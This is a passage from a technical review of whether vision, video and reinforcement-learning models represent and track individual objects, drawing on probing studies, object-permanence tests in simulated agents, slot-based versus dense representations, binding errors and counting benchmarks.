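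But those gains depend on choosing the right object, and for these figures the program chose the cut-out that best fitted the correct answer. When it chose without knowing the answer, accuracy with HQES was 86.8%. On another test, accuracy without the answer fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, which is worse than not cutting anything out. Rubinstein and colleagues present the first set of figures as a measure of the cut-outs' quality and say that selecting the right object remains difficult.

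Someone who works on slot-based networks could object that the comparison is unfair, because HQES learned from 151,000 images that people had outlined, while slot-based networks learn to divide up a scene without being shown any outlines. If the aim is to explain how a child or a machine could discover objects by itself, a model that learned from people's outlines doesn't do that. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that researchers should use all the data available, and that infants also have more to go on than still pictures, including motion and depth.

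They also partly defend the tests on which other methods now outperform slots. Researchers don't know the true list of objects and properties behind a real photograph, so checking whether each slot reproduces a single object is a sensible substitute. But they object that researchers have pursued progress on these tests instead of showing that slots are useful for anything else.

Researchers also use slots for editing images and videos and for question answering. Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, used them to control an image generator so that a user can remove, replace or add one object in a picture or video. Editing an object requires more than its outline, because the generator also needs a description of the object that it can alter separately from the rest.

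Slots don't guarantee good grouping either. *SSR* (2026) notes that slot-based networks may split one object among several slots or merge neighbouring objects, and it corrects their masks using information from DINOv2. A related network, SlotMIM, assigns each patch to one of 512 fixed prototypes. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) points out that two objects of the same category therefore tend to share a prototype and a single representation. Its own method takes object outlines as input.

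Rubinstein and colleagues make a good case that a system can separate the objects in a picture without slot attention. But their method still divides the picture into objects, though by other means, and produces one outline and one embedding for each. A system needs some form of this division whenever its task is to treat two matching cups in one picture as two objects.

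## Persistence in video models and acting agents

When a cyclist rides behind a parked van, a driver waiting to turn has to allow for her even though she is out of sight. Some neuroscientists argue that handling such cases is a major benefit of representing objects. A representation of the cyclist can persist while she is hidden, so the driver can use it to predict where she will reappear and decide when to turn. A network that processes each video frame separately has no information about her once she disappears.

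The argument applies to tasks whose right answer depends on something out of sight, such as reaching into a cupboard for a cup or catching a ball that rolls under a table, but not to labelling a photograph or braking for a car in plain view. Even for hidden things, the record doesn't have to be about a particular individual. By the equivalence test, the driver must remember that a cyclist is behind the van, but she should wait in the same way if a different cyclist has taken that one's place.

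### Pointing to something out of view

Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, tested whether ten trained networks hold information about objects that have left the view. They used recordings of a camera moving through indoor scenes in which nothing else moved, and they left the networks' weights unchanged. A typical trial goes like this:

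1. The network processes between 8 and 24 frames. The target object appears in an earlier frame but is out of view by the last one.
2. The researchers give a probe the network's activity, along with a description of the target. They make the description from the network's own features for the object in frames that show it.
3. The probe outputs the direction of the target from the camera's final position. The error is the angle between this direction and the true one.

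Pointing at random would give an average error of 90°. A probe that had learned only that the targets are never in view would do somewhat better.

The table shows five of the ten networks. Fast3R reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from many pictures, VideoMAE is a masked autoencoder for video, V-JEPA2 predicts the features of hidden parts of a video, and Wan generates video. DINOv2 processes each frame separately. Camera pose is the camera's position and the direction it faces.

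| Network | Pointing error | Reading out camera pose (higher is better) | Separating visible objects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 32.8° | 0.387 | 1.61 |
| VideoMAE | 36.5° | 0.203 | 4.16 |
| V-JEPA2 | 45.3° | 0.185 | 2.92 |
| Wan | 62.4° | 0.065 | 4.93 |
| DINOv2 | 65.4° | 0.041 | 1.38 |

Of the ten networks, DINOv2 was the best at separating visible objects, but its probe pointed much less accurately than VideoMAE's. The networks' ranking for pointing had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their ranking for camera pose (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation), and no higher than 0.43 with their ranking for separating visible objects.

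Geometry helps explain why camera pose matters. Suppose an object was at position $x$ relative to the camera, and the camera has since moved by $t$ and turned by a rotation $R$. If the object has stayed still, its position relative to the camera is now

$$x' = R^{-1}(x - t).$$

If a cup is two metres ahead of a robot, and the robot slides two metres right and then turns 90° right, the cup is 135° to its left. The same calculation would work for a patch of bare floor because, like the ant's sum of its steps, it tracks a place regardless of what is there.

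Fast3R had trained on some of the test scenes, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity. The networks' ranking also depends on which layer the probe reads. In short videos, a middle layer of V-JEPA2 gave an error of 28.8°, slightly better than VideoMAE's best result. Because the ten networks differ in design, size and training data, the correlation alone can't establish that better information about the camera caused better pointing.

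Yin and colleagues also tested whether the probes used earlier frames. When they removed all but the last frame, the error grew by about 10° for V-JEPA2 and Wan. It grew by only 2° for VideoMAE, which could be chance, even though VideoMAE had the second-best score of the ten. Its probe may have relied on how rooms are usually laid out. Given a description of a pillow and a view of a wardrobe, it could have estimated roughly where the bed was. The description came from the network's own activity, so it might also have carried information about where the object had been.

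### A map or a record of the individual

A network could point to hidden objects by keeping a map of places and the features at them, as in "white cup there". This would be Strawson's feature-placing plus a way to update directions as the camera moves. The link with camera pose fits this account, but the experiment couldn't have ruled the account out. Each object in a static scene stays in its place, so a system that stores places gives the same answers as one that stores individuals.

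The weak link with separating visible objects doesn't settle the question either, because that measure covers only objects in view at one moment. A network might separate them well without tracking anything over time, or track objects over time but separate them poorly.

The probe also received help that a household robot would not have. The description told it which object to look for, so the network didn't have to keep that information itself. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that researchers who test one ability and supply the results of the others do part of the hard work for the system. They conclude that existing benchmarks can detect separate abilities but not whether a system can combine them.

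Researchers could tell a map from a record of individuals by moving two identical objects while they are hidden. For example, they could film someone drinking from one of two matching cups on a turntable. A screen then hides the cups but leaves the turntable's rim visible, with two identical marks on opposite sides. In half of the videos, the turntable makes half a turn, so the cups trade places. In the other half, it makes a full turn in the same time. The last frame looks the same in both cases.

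The probe would then have to point to the cup that Anna drank from, knowing only where it stood at the start. A system that remembers the starting place and nothing more would be right in half of the videos. One that updates its record as the turntable moves could be right in all of them. (A swap with no outward sign would not work as a test, because the inputs would be the same with and without it.)

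When Yin and colleagues shuffled the earlier frames for four of the networks, the pointing error changed by less than 1°. Reversing the frames changed it by about 2° at most. Frame order hardly matters in a room where nothing moves, but it would matter a great deal in the turntable videos, where it shows how far the turntable has turned.

Models that answer questions about video already fail an easier version of this test, in which the cups stay in view. When nobody swapped the cups in Liu and Lee's shell-game videos, most models could report almost every time which cup the ball had gone into, even some that gave no reasoning. After several swaps, they did no better than guessing, even with two cups. Gemini-3 did worse than most on the videos without swaps because it often described swaps that hadn't happened. Its accuracy became nearly perfect when Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at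 the start.

### Surprise at impossible events

Another way to test for persistence adapts the looking-time experiments on infants to video models, with prediction error in place of looking time. Researchers show the model two matching clips, one of which contains an impossible event, and compute how badly the model predicts each. If $z_t$ is the embedding of what appears at time $t$ and $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of it, one measure of surprise is

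$$S_t = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert.$$

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that the method assumes a model whose predictions follow real physics will have lower surprise scores for the possible clip. Guessing would pick the right clip half the time.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a difficult test of this kind, with realistic scenes and moving cameras. It covers four principles: objects don't vanish, they move along unbroken paths, they don't pass through each other, and their properties don't change without cause. The prediction-based models it tested scored around chance overall, although some scored above 65% on vanishing objects or broken paths. These models had done much better on the original IntPhys, which used simpler scenes.

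Later researchers trained probes to judge from a model's activity whether a clip was possible. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), the probes scored between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, whether the model generated video or only encoded it. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World* (2026) reports about 58% for a large version of V-JEPA2. About 98% of the time, a probe on the same model could tell which of four appearances a clip had. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, but they suggest that a clip's appearance is much easier to read out than whether it is possible.

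A probe's score also differs from a surprise score because the probe learns from clips that people have labelled as possible or impossible. It may therefore pick up on something that the model's own predictions don't reflect. Surprise scores usually average the error over the whole clip, so a model could get a pair right because of an error in an unrelated part of the picture. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that most tests record which clip is impossible, but not when or where the evidence appears. It marks the region where the two clips first differ and measures the error there.

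A model could pass all of these tests without tracking individual objects. Suppose a white cup goes behind a screen. If the screen lifts to reveal an empty table, a model that expected a white cup there will make a large prediction error. If an exact duplicate has replaced the cup, the error will be small, as it should be, because nothing in the video is impossible. The tests have to use events that leave visible evidence, so they can't use a swap between identical cups.

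Broken paths are the hardest case to explain without assuming that a model represents individual objects. As in the infant experiment with two screens, a cup that seems to skip the gap is impossible only if there is just one cup. Surprise at such a clip therefore suggests that the model expects a certain number of cups, which is some evidence of individuation. But the model could also be surprised because it has learned that such sequences are rare, as Hildebrandt and colleagues suggested for infants. Yin and colleagues say that V-JEPA's surprise scores are good on several of these principles, but that telling possible events from impossible ones doesn't directly measure whether a model tracks a hidden object.

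### Hidden objects in generated video

A video generator often has to draw an object again after it has been out of view. The returning object should have the right appearance and position, and reflect any change that was under way when it disappeared. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten models against 360 real or simulated reference videos in which objects disappear and reappear, and found that none could redraw the objects reliably.

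Video generators have particular trouble with such changes. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) asked generators for scenes in which water pours or ice melts and then something blocks the view, the lights go off or the camera turns away. The generators had difficulty keeping the process going while it was out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 generators on 9,600 videos. According to Yin and colleagues' summary of its finding, an object that comes back into view is usually in the state it was in when it left. For example, an ice cube that was half melted when the camera turned away would still be half melted when the camera turned back.

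A generator could produce that result by copying the object's last appearance. This would be a kind of persistence, but it would not record what happened to the object in the meantime.

Training on suitable examples may help. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 150 programs that create scenes with hidden or solid objects, and used them to produce 1.5 million training samples. They also made a 300-question exam, on which people rated 14 video generators. A model they fine-tuned on the new data did best in its category. Since the exam and the training data draw on the same set of programs, some of this gain may come from familiarity with the scenes.

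It is also unclear what "the same object" means in generated video. In a film of a real kitchen, there is a fact about whether the cup that comes back into view is the one that left. A generated film shows no real cup, so the returning cup can be the same one only within the film's story. Looking the same isn't enough, because a different but matching cup in the story would look the same too.

Researchers could test whether a video model tracks object identity by asking for a video in which someone drops a coin into one of two matching cups, swaps the cups in plain view and then tips both over. The coin should fall out of the cup it went into. A model that still places the coin at its original location would show it falling from the wrong cup, even if both cups looked perfect throughout.

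### Agents that search for hidden rewards

A robot also has to act on what it remembers. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to predict a camera movement towards the view in a goal picture. Replacing the goal with a different one turned the predicted movement by 30° to 46°, but the right goal didn't reliably lead to more progress than the wrong one.

Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, proposed testing artificial agents with experiments designed for animals. They argued that an agent can learn complex tasks in a simulated world full of objects by exploiting correlations between pixels. In their view, to respond to an object as an object, an agent must also be able to act on the fact that the object still exists when hidden, has a back, and may have something behind it.

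The Animal-AI environment is a simulated arena built for such experiments, in which an agent collects coloured balls that count as food. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three tasks in this environment. In the first, a ball falls into one of three walled areas, and the agent has to climb the right ramp to get it. In the second, the ball falls into one of several holes in the floor. In the third, which comes from research on chicks, the ball rolls to one side and may end up behind a wall. Each task had control versions in which the ball stayed visible.

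They tested two kinds of trained agent. PPO learns directly which actions bring reward, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will happen next. A third agent followed simple rules, such as going towards visible balls and around walls, and had no memory. The trained agents in the table had practised on basic tasks and on all the visible versions, but not on the hidden ones. The numbers are percentages of tasks passed.

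| Agent | Walled areas: visible | Walled areas: hidden | Holes: visible | Holes: hidden | Rolling ball: visible | Rolling ball: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| PPO | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 1.6 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Simple rules | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | about 48 |

Thirty children aged four to seven passed 73.6% of the tasks they played. The agent with simple rules passed 42.8% overall, more than any trained agent.

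The results for the holes are the clearest evidence that Dreamer-v3 couldn't find hidden objects. It reached the ball in most of the versions where the ball was visible, but hardly ever when it was hidden. Its failure with the walled areas is harder to interpret, because it also failed when it could see the ball. As with the dogs distracted by the moving container, something other than memory may have been the problem.

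The rolling-ball task has the opposite problem, because an agent can pass it without remembering the ball. The agent with simple rules, which had no memory, passed nearly half of the hidden versions, apparently because an agent that goes around walls will often come across the ball anyway. Another version of Dreamer-v3, which had practised on some hidden tasks, passed 25.4%, well above random but below the agent with simple rules.

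Voudouris and colleagues chose the tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. An agent that returned to where it last saw the ball could pass the tasks with walled areas and holes. That strategy often fails in the rolling-ball tasks, because the lights sometimes go out before the ball has reached either side. An agent that looked behind the largest wall could pass many of the rolling-ball tasks but would fail the others.

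Researchers can also check their methods on agents whose abilities they already know. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) used 30 artificial agents built for the study. Some were "fraudsters" that behaved as if they understood that hidden objects continue to exist, but didn't. Others did understand this but had some other weakness.

Even passing all three tasks would not have shown that an agent tracks individuals, because each task depends on where the ball is, and the hiding places never move. Shanahan and colleagues describe a harder test from animal research, in which the experimenter puts food under one of several cups and then moves the cups. An agent that goes to where it last saw the food will choose the wrong cup. To pass, it would have to follow only the cup with the food, as in the shell game.

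### Slots in robot control

If tracking a hidden object is difficult, engineers might build in a separate representation for each object and see whether robots do better. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, compared three frozen vision networks on a simulated robot arm. SAVi extends slot attention to video by starting each frame's slots from those of the previous frame. R3M and DINO give the robot an undivided representation of the scene. For each network, they trained the part that chooses actions by having it imitate 2,000 successful attempts at each task.

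| Task and setting | SAVi | R3M | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the red cube to a target | 69% | 88% | 0% |
| Push, with new colours for the other objects | 55% | 26% | 0% |
| Push, with new background colours | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Push, with new sizes for the other objects | 56% | 76% | 0% |
| Pick up the red cube and move it to a set position | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Put the red cube in a bin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

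With SAVi, the robot coped much better when the other objects had new colours, probably because the cube had its own slot, so changes to the other objects disturbed its representation less. But R3M was better at pushing in the other settings. The robot could also recover from a bad push with R3M, whereas it tended to get stuck with SAVi.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slots. SAVi was trained on images from the same tasks, while R3M and DINO were trained on other data, though SAVi was also about 25 times smaller. The tasks also didn't require remembering which cube was which, because the target could be identified by its red colour in any frame.

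*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) introduces COMET, a system that uses slots for planning. COMET predicts how each slot will change after a possible action and searches through sequences of actions for a good one. The paper compares COMET with UniZero, which plans in a similar way with an undivided representation, and with other slot-based systems.

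COMET had the highest average score across eight tasks early in training. It did best on visually simple tasks with one target and several distractors. It did no better than its competitors at lifting a block, probably because its vision network sometimes put the block and the background into a single slot. OCDreamer, which also uses slots, did better than COMET on that task, so the way COMET uses imperfect slots may also contribute to the problem.

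Most of COMET's tasks, like those of Chapin and colleagues, seem to be solvable without tracking individual objects. In a shooting game called *Defend the Line*, for example, each monster dies after one shot, so a player can aim at whichever monster is most dangerous now without remembering which ones it has already hit.

Yet COMET's training does require something like persistence. To learn to predict the next state, it compares each predicted slot $\hat s^{\,i}$ with the slot of the same number in the next frame, and tries to reduce

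$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat s^{\,i}_{t+1} - s^{\,i}_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of slots. Suppose COMET correctly predicts that a red cube will be on the left and a blue one on the right. If the vision network then puts the blue cube in the slot that held the red one, both comparisons will give a large error, though the prediction was right. To prevent this, Vakhitov and colleagues start each frame's slots from the previous frame's slots when the vision network doesn't already keep them in order.

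This requirement comes from the way COMET compares slots, not from the tasks. An engineer could compare the two sets of slots in whatever order fits best, and the error would disappear. That change would do no harm if the robot could use any red cube. But if it had to bring back a particular one of two identical cubes, it would need some other record of which slot now held the right one.

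## Whether answering questions about a scene requires objects

A robot that has to push a red cube only needs to find something red. A robot that also answers questions seems to need more, because its owner can ask how many cups there are, whether two of them match, or which one Anna drank from. Someone might therefore argue that question answering is a special case:

1. Questions name, count, compare and re-identify things.
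2. The right answers to an open set of such questions depend on which thing is which.
3. A system that always answers correctly must therefore keep those cases apart.
4. It therefore needs a persistent ontology of objects, meaning a stock of individual things that it represents as the same from one moment to the next.

This is partly right, because a question is one kind of continuation in the equivalence test, so allowing more questions can only add to the histories that a system has to distinguish. But how much a question requires of the system depends on what the question is about and on what the system can still observe when someone asks it.

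### Questions that need less than identity

In most tests of visual question answering, each question is about a single picture, which would look the same if two identical cups in it had been swapped. Answering can require a system to treat the cups as two separate objects, but never to recognise either of them again later.

To answer "Is anything red?", a system only needs to detect a feature. It could also estimate the answer to "How many cups are there?" without picking out each cup. If all the pictures show similar cups at a similar distance, it could use the total area that looks like cup.

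Models trained only on questions and answers can learn shortcuts of this kind. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to count coloured shapes and give the number straight away. It learned to do this with pictures of up to ten shapes, but its accuracy dropped to 0% on pictures with more.

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained the model to say whether a picture contained a particular coloured letter, such as a blue H. In training, the letter appeared at most once. The model did worse when there were several copies, even though several should be easier to find than one. They conclude that it had picked up statistical regularities in the training pictures and had not learned to search or count. Those regularities were enough to answer the training questions.

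A system can also divide a picture into objects and then discard the division before it answers. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) describes an image classifier that crops out likely objects and scores each crop for concepts such as "dog". When two crops overlap heavily, it keeps only one, to avoid counting the same dog twice. It then pools the scores across the crops. If it keeps only the highest score for each concept, two dogs can look the same as one. If it counts the crops in which each concept appears, the final layer can use the totals to recognise a class such as "Pair of Pets", although no total represents a particular dog.

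An open set of questions about the past can include where any of three identical cups began, and the right answer depends on which cup is which, as it did in the shell game. The second step of the argument is therefore correct for questions about what has happened to particular things, but false for questions about one picture, no matter how many of them people ask.

### Working out identity when somebody asks

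A model that still has access to the image can process it again for each question, so it doesn't have to store what the scene contains. The third step fails for such systems if "keep those cases apart" means storing the answer in advance, because they only need to keep information from which they can compute it.

Storing a picture takes more space than storing a list of the objects in it. The system in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes each picture as a list of objects, which takes up less than 100 bytes. Systems that go back to the picture for each question have to store the picture, or features computed from it, which takes at least 20,000 bytes. But the list is only useful for questions its designers foresaw. If it records only colours and shapes, it can't be used to answer which cube has a scratch.

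Going back is harder with a video, because the system may have to follow an object all the way through it. Liu and Lee point out that whether it has to depends on what the objects look like. When a ball is hidden under one of several cups and the cups are swapped around, a model can note the colour of the ball's cup and look for it in the last frame, as long as every cup has its own colour. If the cups are identical, the model has to combine all the swaps in the right order.

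A model also has to perceive the swaps. The older test VideoReasonBench includes similar tasks in which arrows drawn on the video show what is changing places. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on that test but close to chance on Liu and Lee's videos, which have no arrows. The tests differ in other ways too, but the gap in scores suggests that recognising swaps was a large part of what made Liu and Lee's videos difficult.

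Liu and Lee also trained a model on the videos paired with only the correct final answers. Even with plenty of training, it didn't learn the shell game, whereas the model that wrote out the object's path did. So a running record of the object's location helped even though the model had the whole video. But the model needed that record for only one object, and only while working out the answer, which is much less than a persistent ontology.

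### A system built around a list of objects

Justin Johnson and colleagues introduced CLEVR in 2017 as a test made up of computer-generated pictures of simple solids and computer-generated questions about them. Yi and colleagues' system for CLEVR is neuro-symbolic, meaning that neural networks interpret the picture and the question, and ordinary code does the reasoning.

Suppose the question is "How many rubber cubes are left of the large sphere?" An object detector first outlines each solid and labels its size, colour, material and shape. A second network then estimates where each solid is. The result is a table with one row per object. For a picture with five solids, it might look like this, with lower positions farther to the left:

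| Row | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | blue | metal | sphere | 1.0 |
| 2 | small | red | rubber | cube | −2.0 |
| 3 | small | red | rubber | cube | −0.5 |
| 4 | small | green | metal | cylinder | −1.0 |
| 5 | large | grey | rubber | cube | 2.5 |

Another network translates the question into a short program, which runs on the table and never touches the picture:

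1. Start with all five rows.
2. Keep the large objects, which leaves rows 1 and 5.
3. Keep the spheres, which leaves row 1.
4. Check that exactly one row is left, because the question says "the large sphere".
5. Find everything to the left of that object, which gives rows 2, 3 and 4.
6. Keep the rubber objects, which leaves rows 2 and 3.
7. Keep the cubes, which again leaves rows 2 and 3.
8. Count the rows. The answer is 2.

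Rows 2 and 3 describe identical cubes that differ only in position. The table therefore represents them as two separate objects, but swapping their row numbers would not change the answer to any question. Given another picture of the same cubes, the system makes a new table with no link to the old one.

Yi and colleagues' system, which uses an explicit list of the objects in a scene, answered 99.8% of CLEVR's questions correctly, and 99.7% of those about counting. Among the systems they compare it with that have no such list, MAC scored 98.9% overall and 97.1% on counting, and an earlier one scored 73.2% and 59.7%. People scored 92.6% and 86.7%. So by 2018, a network could do nearly as well on CLEVR without an explicit list of objects, though the list still helped a little with counting.

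A system that answers questions from a table of objects also needs the table to be accurate. In a variant of CLEVR, the training pictures contain cubes in four colours and cylinders in four others, and the test pictures swap the colours. Yi and colleagues' system answered only 63.9% of questions about the swapped pictures correctly, while a network without an object table scored 78.8%. The part that labels objects had learned to identify shape by colour, so it put the wrong shapes into the table. When Yi and colleagues had it identify shape from grey pictures, the score rose to 98.4%.

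Their system also had to learn from 270 questions that came with the correct program. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) removed this requirement but still represented scenes as objects.

Systems like these represent objects because their engineers designed them to. Their success shows that a list of objects is enough to answer questions of this kind, but not that it is necessary. A network trained only on questions is a better test case. If such a network divided the scene into objects without being designed to, that would be some evidence that the task favours objects.

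### Slots against patches

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) compares dense and object-centric representations within otherwise similar systems. DINOv2 represents a picture densely, as 256 vectors for small patches, and DINOSAURv2 uses slot attention to condense DINOv2's output into seven slots. A transformer received either the patches or the slots, along with a question, and chose an answer.

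Kapl and colleagues tested whether the system could answer questions about new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube when it had trained only on red cubes and blue spheres. They used three artificial worlds, CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C. In CLEVRTex, shapes, sizes and materials combine into 192 kinds of object. They kept a fifth of the combinations for testing. The easy training set contained 80% of all combinations, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. For Super-CLEVR they used 10%, 5% and 1%, because the task was otherwise too easy. Every set had 40,000 training pictures, with about 42 questions per picture.

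The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the new combinations, for a transformer with two layers and one with five.

| World | Training set | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | Easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex | Medium | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex | Hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
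| Super-CLEVR | Easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Medium | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR | Hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| MOVi-C | Easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C | Medium | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| MOVi-C | Hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

With the smaller transformer, slots did better than patches in eight of nine cases. With the larger one, patches did better on all the easy sets and two of the medium ones, and slots and patches nearly tied on the hard sets. Kapl and colleagues still describe object-centric representations as superior in the harder settings.

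Slots also did better than patches when there was less training data. On the easy MOVi-C set, even with the larger transformer, patches caught up only when the system trained on all 40,000 pictures. On the easy Super-CLEVR set, patches needed one and a half times as much computing to match the best result with slots, and three times as much to get 3.5 points ahead. These figures cover only the transformer that answers the questions, not the separate training that the slots needed on each set of pictures.

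Having fewer vectors doesn't explain the advantage of slots. Kapl and colleagues sorted DINOv2's patches into seven clusters and used the average of each. With the smaller transformer, accuracy on the easy CLEVRTex set was 16.5 points lower than with the full set of patches.

These results show that slots help a model learn to answer questions about new combinations with less data and computing. But the questions do not require slots, since models using patches matched and even outperformed those using slots when given more of both.

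Giving a system a correct list of objects doesn't ensure that it learns to reason about them in general. Kapl and colleagues gave one system the true properties of every object in the scene. After training on the hard CLEVRTex set, it answered almost perfectly about familiar combinations but struggled to reach 80% on new ones.

The comparison leaves open whether a system could answer these questions without representing objects in any form. Li and colleagues could use a probe to identify which of DINOv2's patches belong to the same object, so the dense system may have used information about objects without having a separate slot for each one. The fourth step of the argument goes too far if it requires a particular format, such as a table or slots, but some grouping of features may still be necessary.

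### Binding errors

A model that registers features without grouping them properly should mistakenly combine features from different objects. In a picture with a green square and a red circle, it might report a red square. People make such mistakes too when they see a picture only briefly. With more time, they can attend to one object after another.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for these mistakes. In one task, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the number of objects grew. In comparable searches where all the other shapes were red, so that color alone identified the target, the models scored perfectly even with 50 distractors.

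In another task, the models had to list every object in a picture. Campbell and colleagues counted the groups of three objects whose features were easy to mix up. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. The more such groups a picture contained, the more mistakes the models made. The number of objects also mattered, but it didn't explain the errors by itself.

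When GPT-4v had to report the features of every object in a visual puzzle, showing each pair of objects in its own picture instead of all of them in a single picture raised the share of puzzles it got right from 85% to 100%.

Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' reuse of the same codes for "green" and "triangle" in every object. This reuse lets a model handle combinations it has never encountered, but the codes of different objects can interfere. A model with a different code for every combination would have no separate color and shape codes to mix up. Haputhanthri and colleagues later found support for this explanation in Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model. Its code for a red T resembled its codes for other red letters and for other Ts, as expected if objects share color and shape codes.

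### Places as indexes

Researchers have since found part of the mechanism that keeps an object's features together in such a model. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave the open model Qwen2-VL a picture and a caption that described all but one of the objects. To complete the caption, the model first computed the missing object's position, in about layers 18 to 21. In the following layers, it used that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

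They tested this by swapping the place codes of two objects, $A$ and $B$. Attention decides which patches to read from by comparing vectors called keys. Assouel and colleagues computed $D$, the average difference between keys at the two places, and changed the keys as follows:

$$K'_A = K_A + D, \qquad K'_B = K_B - D.$$

After a swap of the place codes for objects $A$ and $B$, the model tended to give the colour of $B$ when asked for the colour of $A$. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in the layers that fetch features, which is strong evidence that the model uses the place codes.

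The model's place codes were weaker in pictures where objects shared colours and shapes. In a four-by-four grid, the model named the missing object correctly 79% of the time when the objects had distinct features and 59% when they shared them. Giving it stronger place codes, taken from pictures with distinct objects, raised its accuracy on shared-feature pictures from 59% to 70%, so weak place codes cause about half of the difference.

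Assouel and colleagues compare these codes to Pylyshyn's visual indexes, but a visual index stays with an object as the object moves. A code for a place fits Clark's account of perception better, in which the senses assign features to places. In a still picture, a system can distinguish two objects using either indexes or place codes.

Models make fewer binding errors when they process objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to write the coordinates, colour and shape of each object before answering. This version could count 11 to 15 shapes after training on no more than ten, and it could find letters that appeared several times. On real photographs, it did better with larger numbers of objects than the version that answered directly, though both struggled.

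The researchers also examined Molmo, a model whose developers had trained it to point at objects as it counts them. Its attention moved from one object to the next along with the coordinates it wrote. When the researchers made it attend to an object it had already counted, it pointed at that object again, then resumed where it had left off without repeating the objects in between. The model apparently keeps a record that separates counted objects from uncounted ones. This is enough to produce a total and doesn't require distinguishing the counted objects from each other.

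*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding visual structure to pictures of three-dimensional scenes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's target-finding score from 0.80 to 0.86.

### Counting identical things in 2026

Newer models differ greatly in how well they count. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine of them on black dots and on photographs. They also let the models put numbered tags on a picture, and checked whether each tag was on an object and whether any object had two. The table shows five of the models. The second column gives the largest number of dots up to which a model was right at least 80% of the time. The first three columns of results are for answers without tags.

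| Model | Dots | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects | Objects without a tag, per 100 | Duplicate tags, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52% | 14.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51% | 22.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24% | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12% | 79.4 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14% | 47.4 | 10.2 |

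Some objects count as untagged because a model pointed too imprecisely, so these figures partly measure how precisely the models point. Tagging rarely made the answers more accurate, but the tags show how the models miscount. In crowded scenes, their errors were mostly missed objects and seldom double counts.

A correct total doesn't depend on which object is counted first. Jia and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on the order by having them tag the objects in the same picture in opposite orders. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, reversing the order changed the answer barely more often than repeating the same order did. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, reversing the order changed the answer 51.5 percentage points more often than repeating it did.

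Counting objects is harder in video. The videos in *CountVideoBench* (2026) contain a single kind of stationary object, yet the best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the exact number only 27.6% of the time. Eleven of the models gained more than 13 percentage points when answers within 10% counted as correct, which suggests that they were often estimating.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result with the dots contrasts sharply with that of Gemini-3-Pro, an earlier model in the same family, which did no better than guessing in the shell game with three identical cups. The dots are as alike as the cups, but they don't move, so a model can tell them apart by position. Once the cups move, position alone no longer shows which is which.

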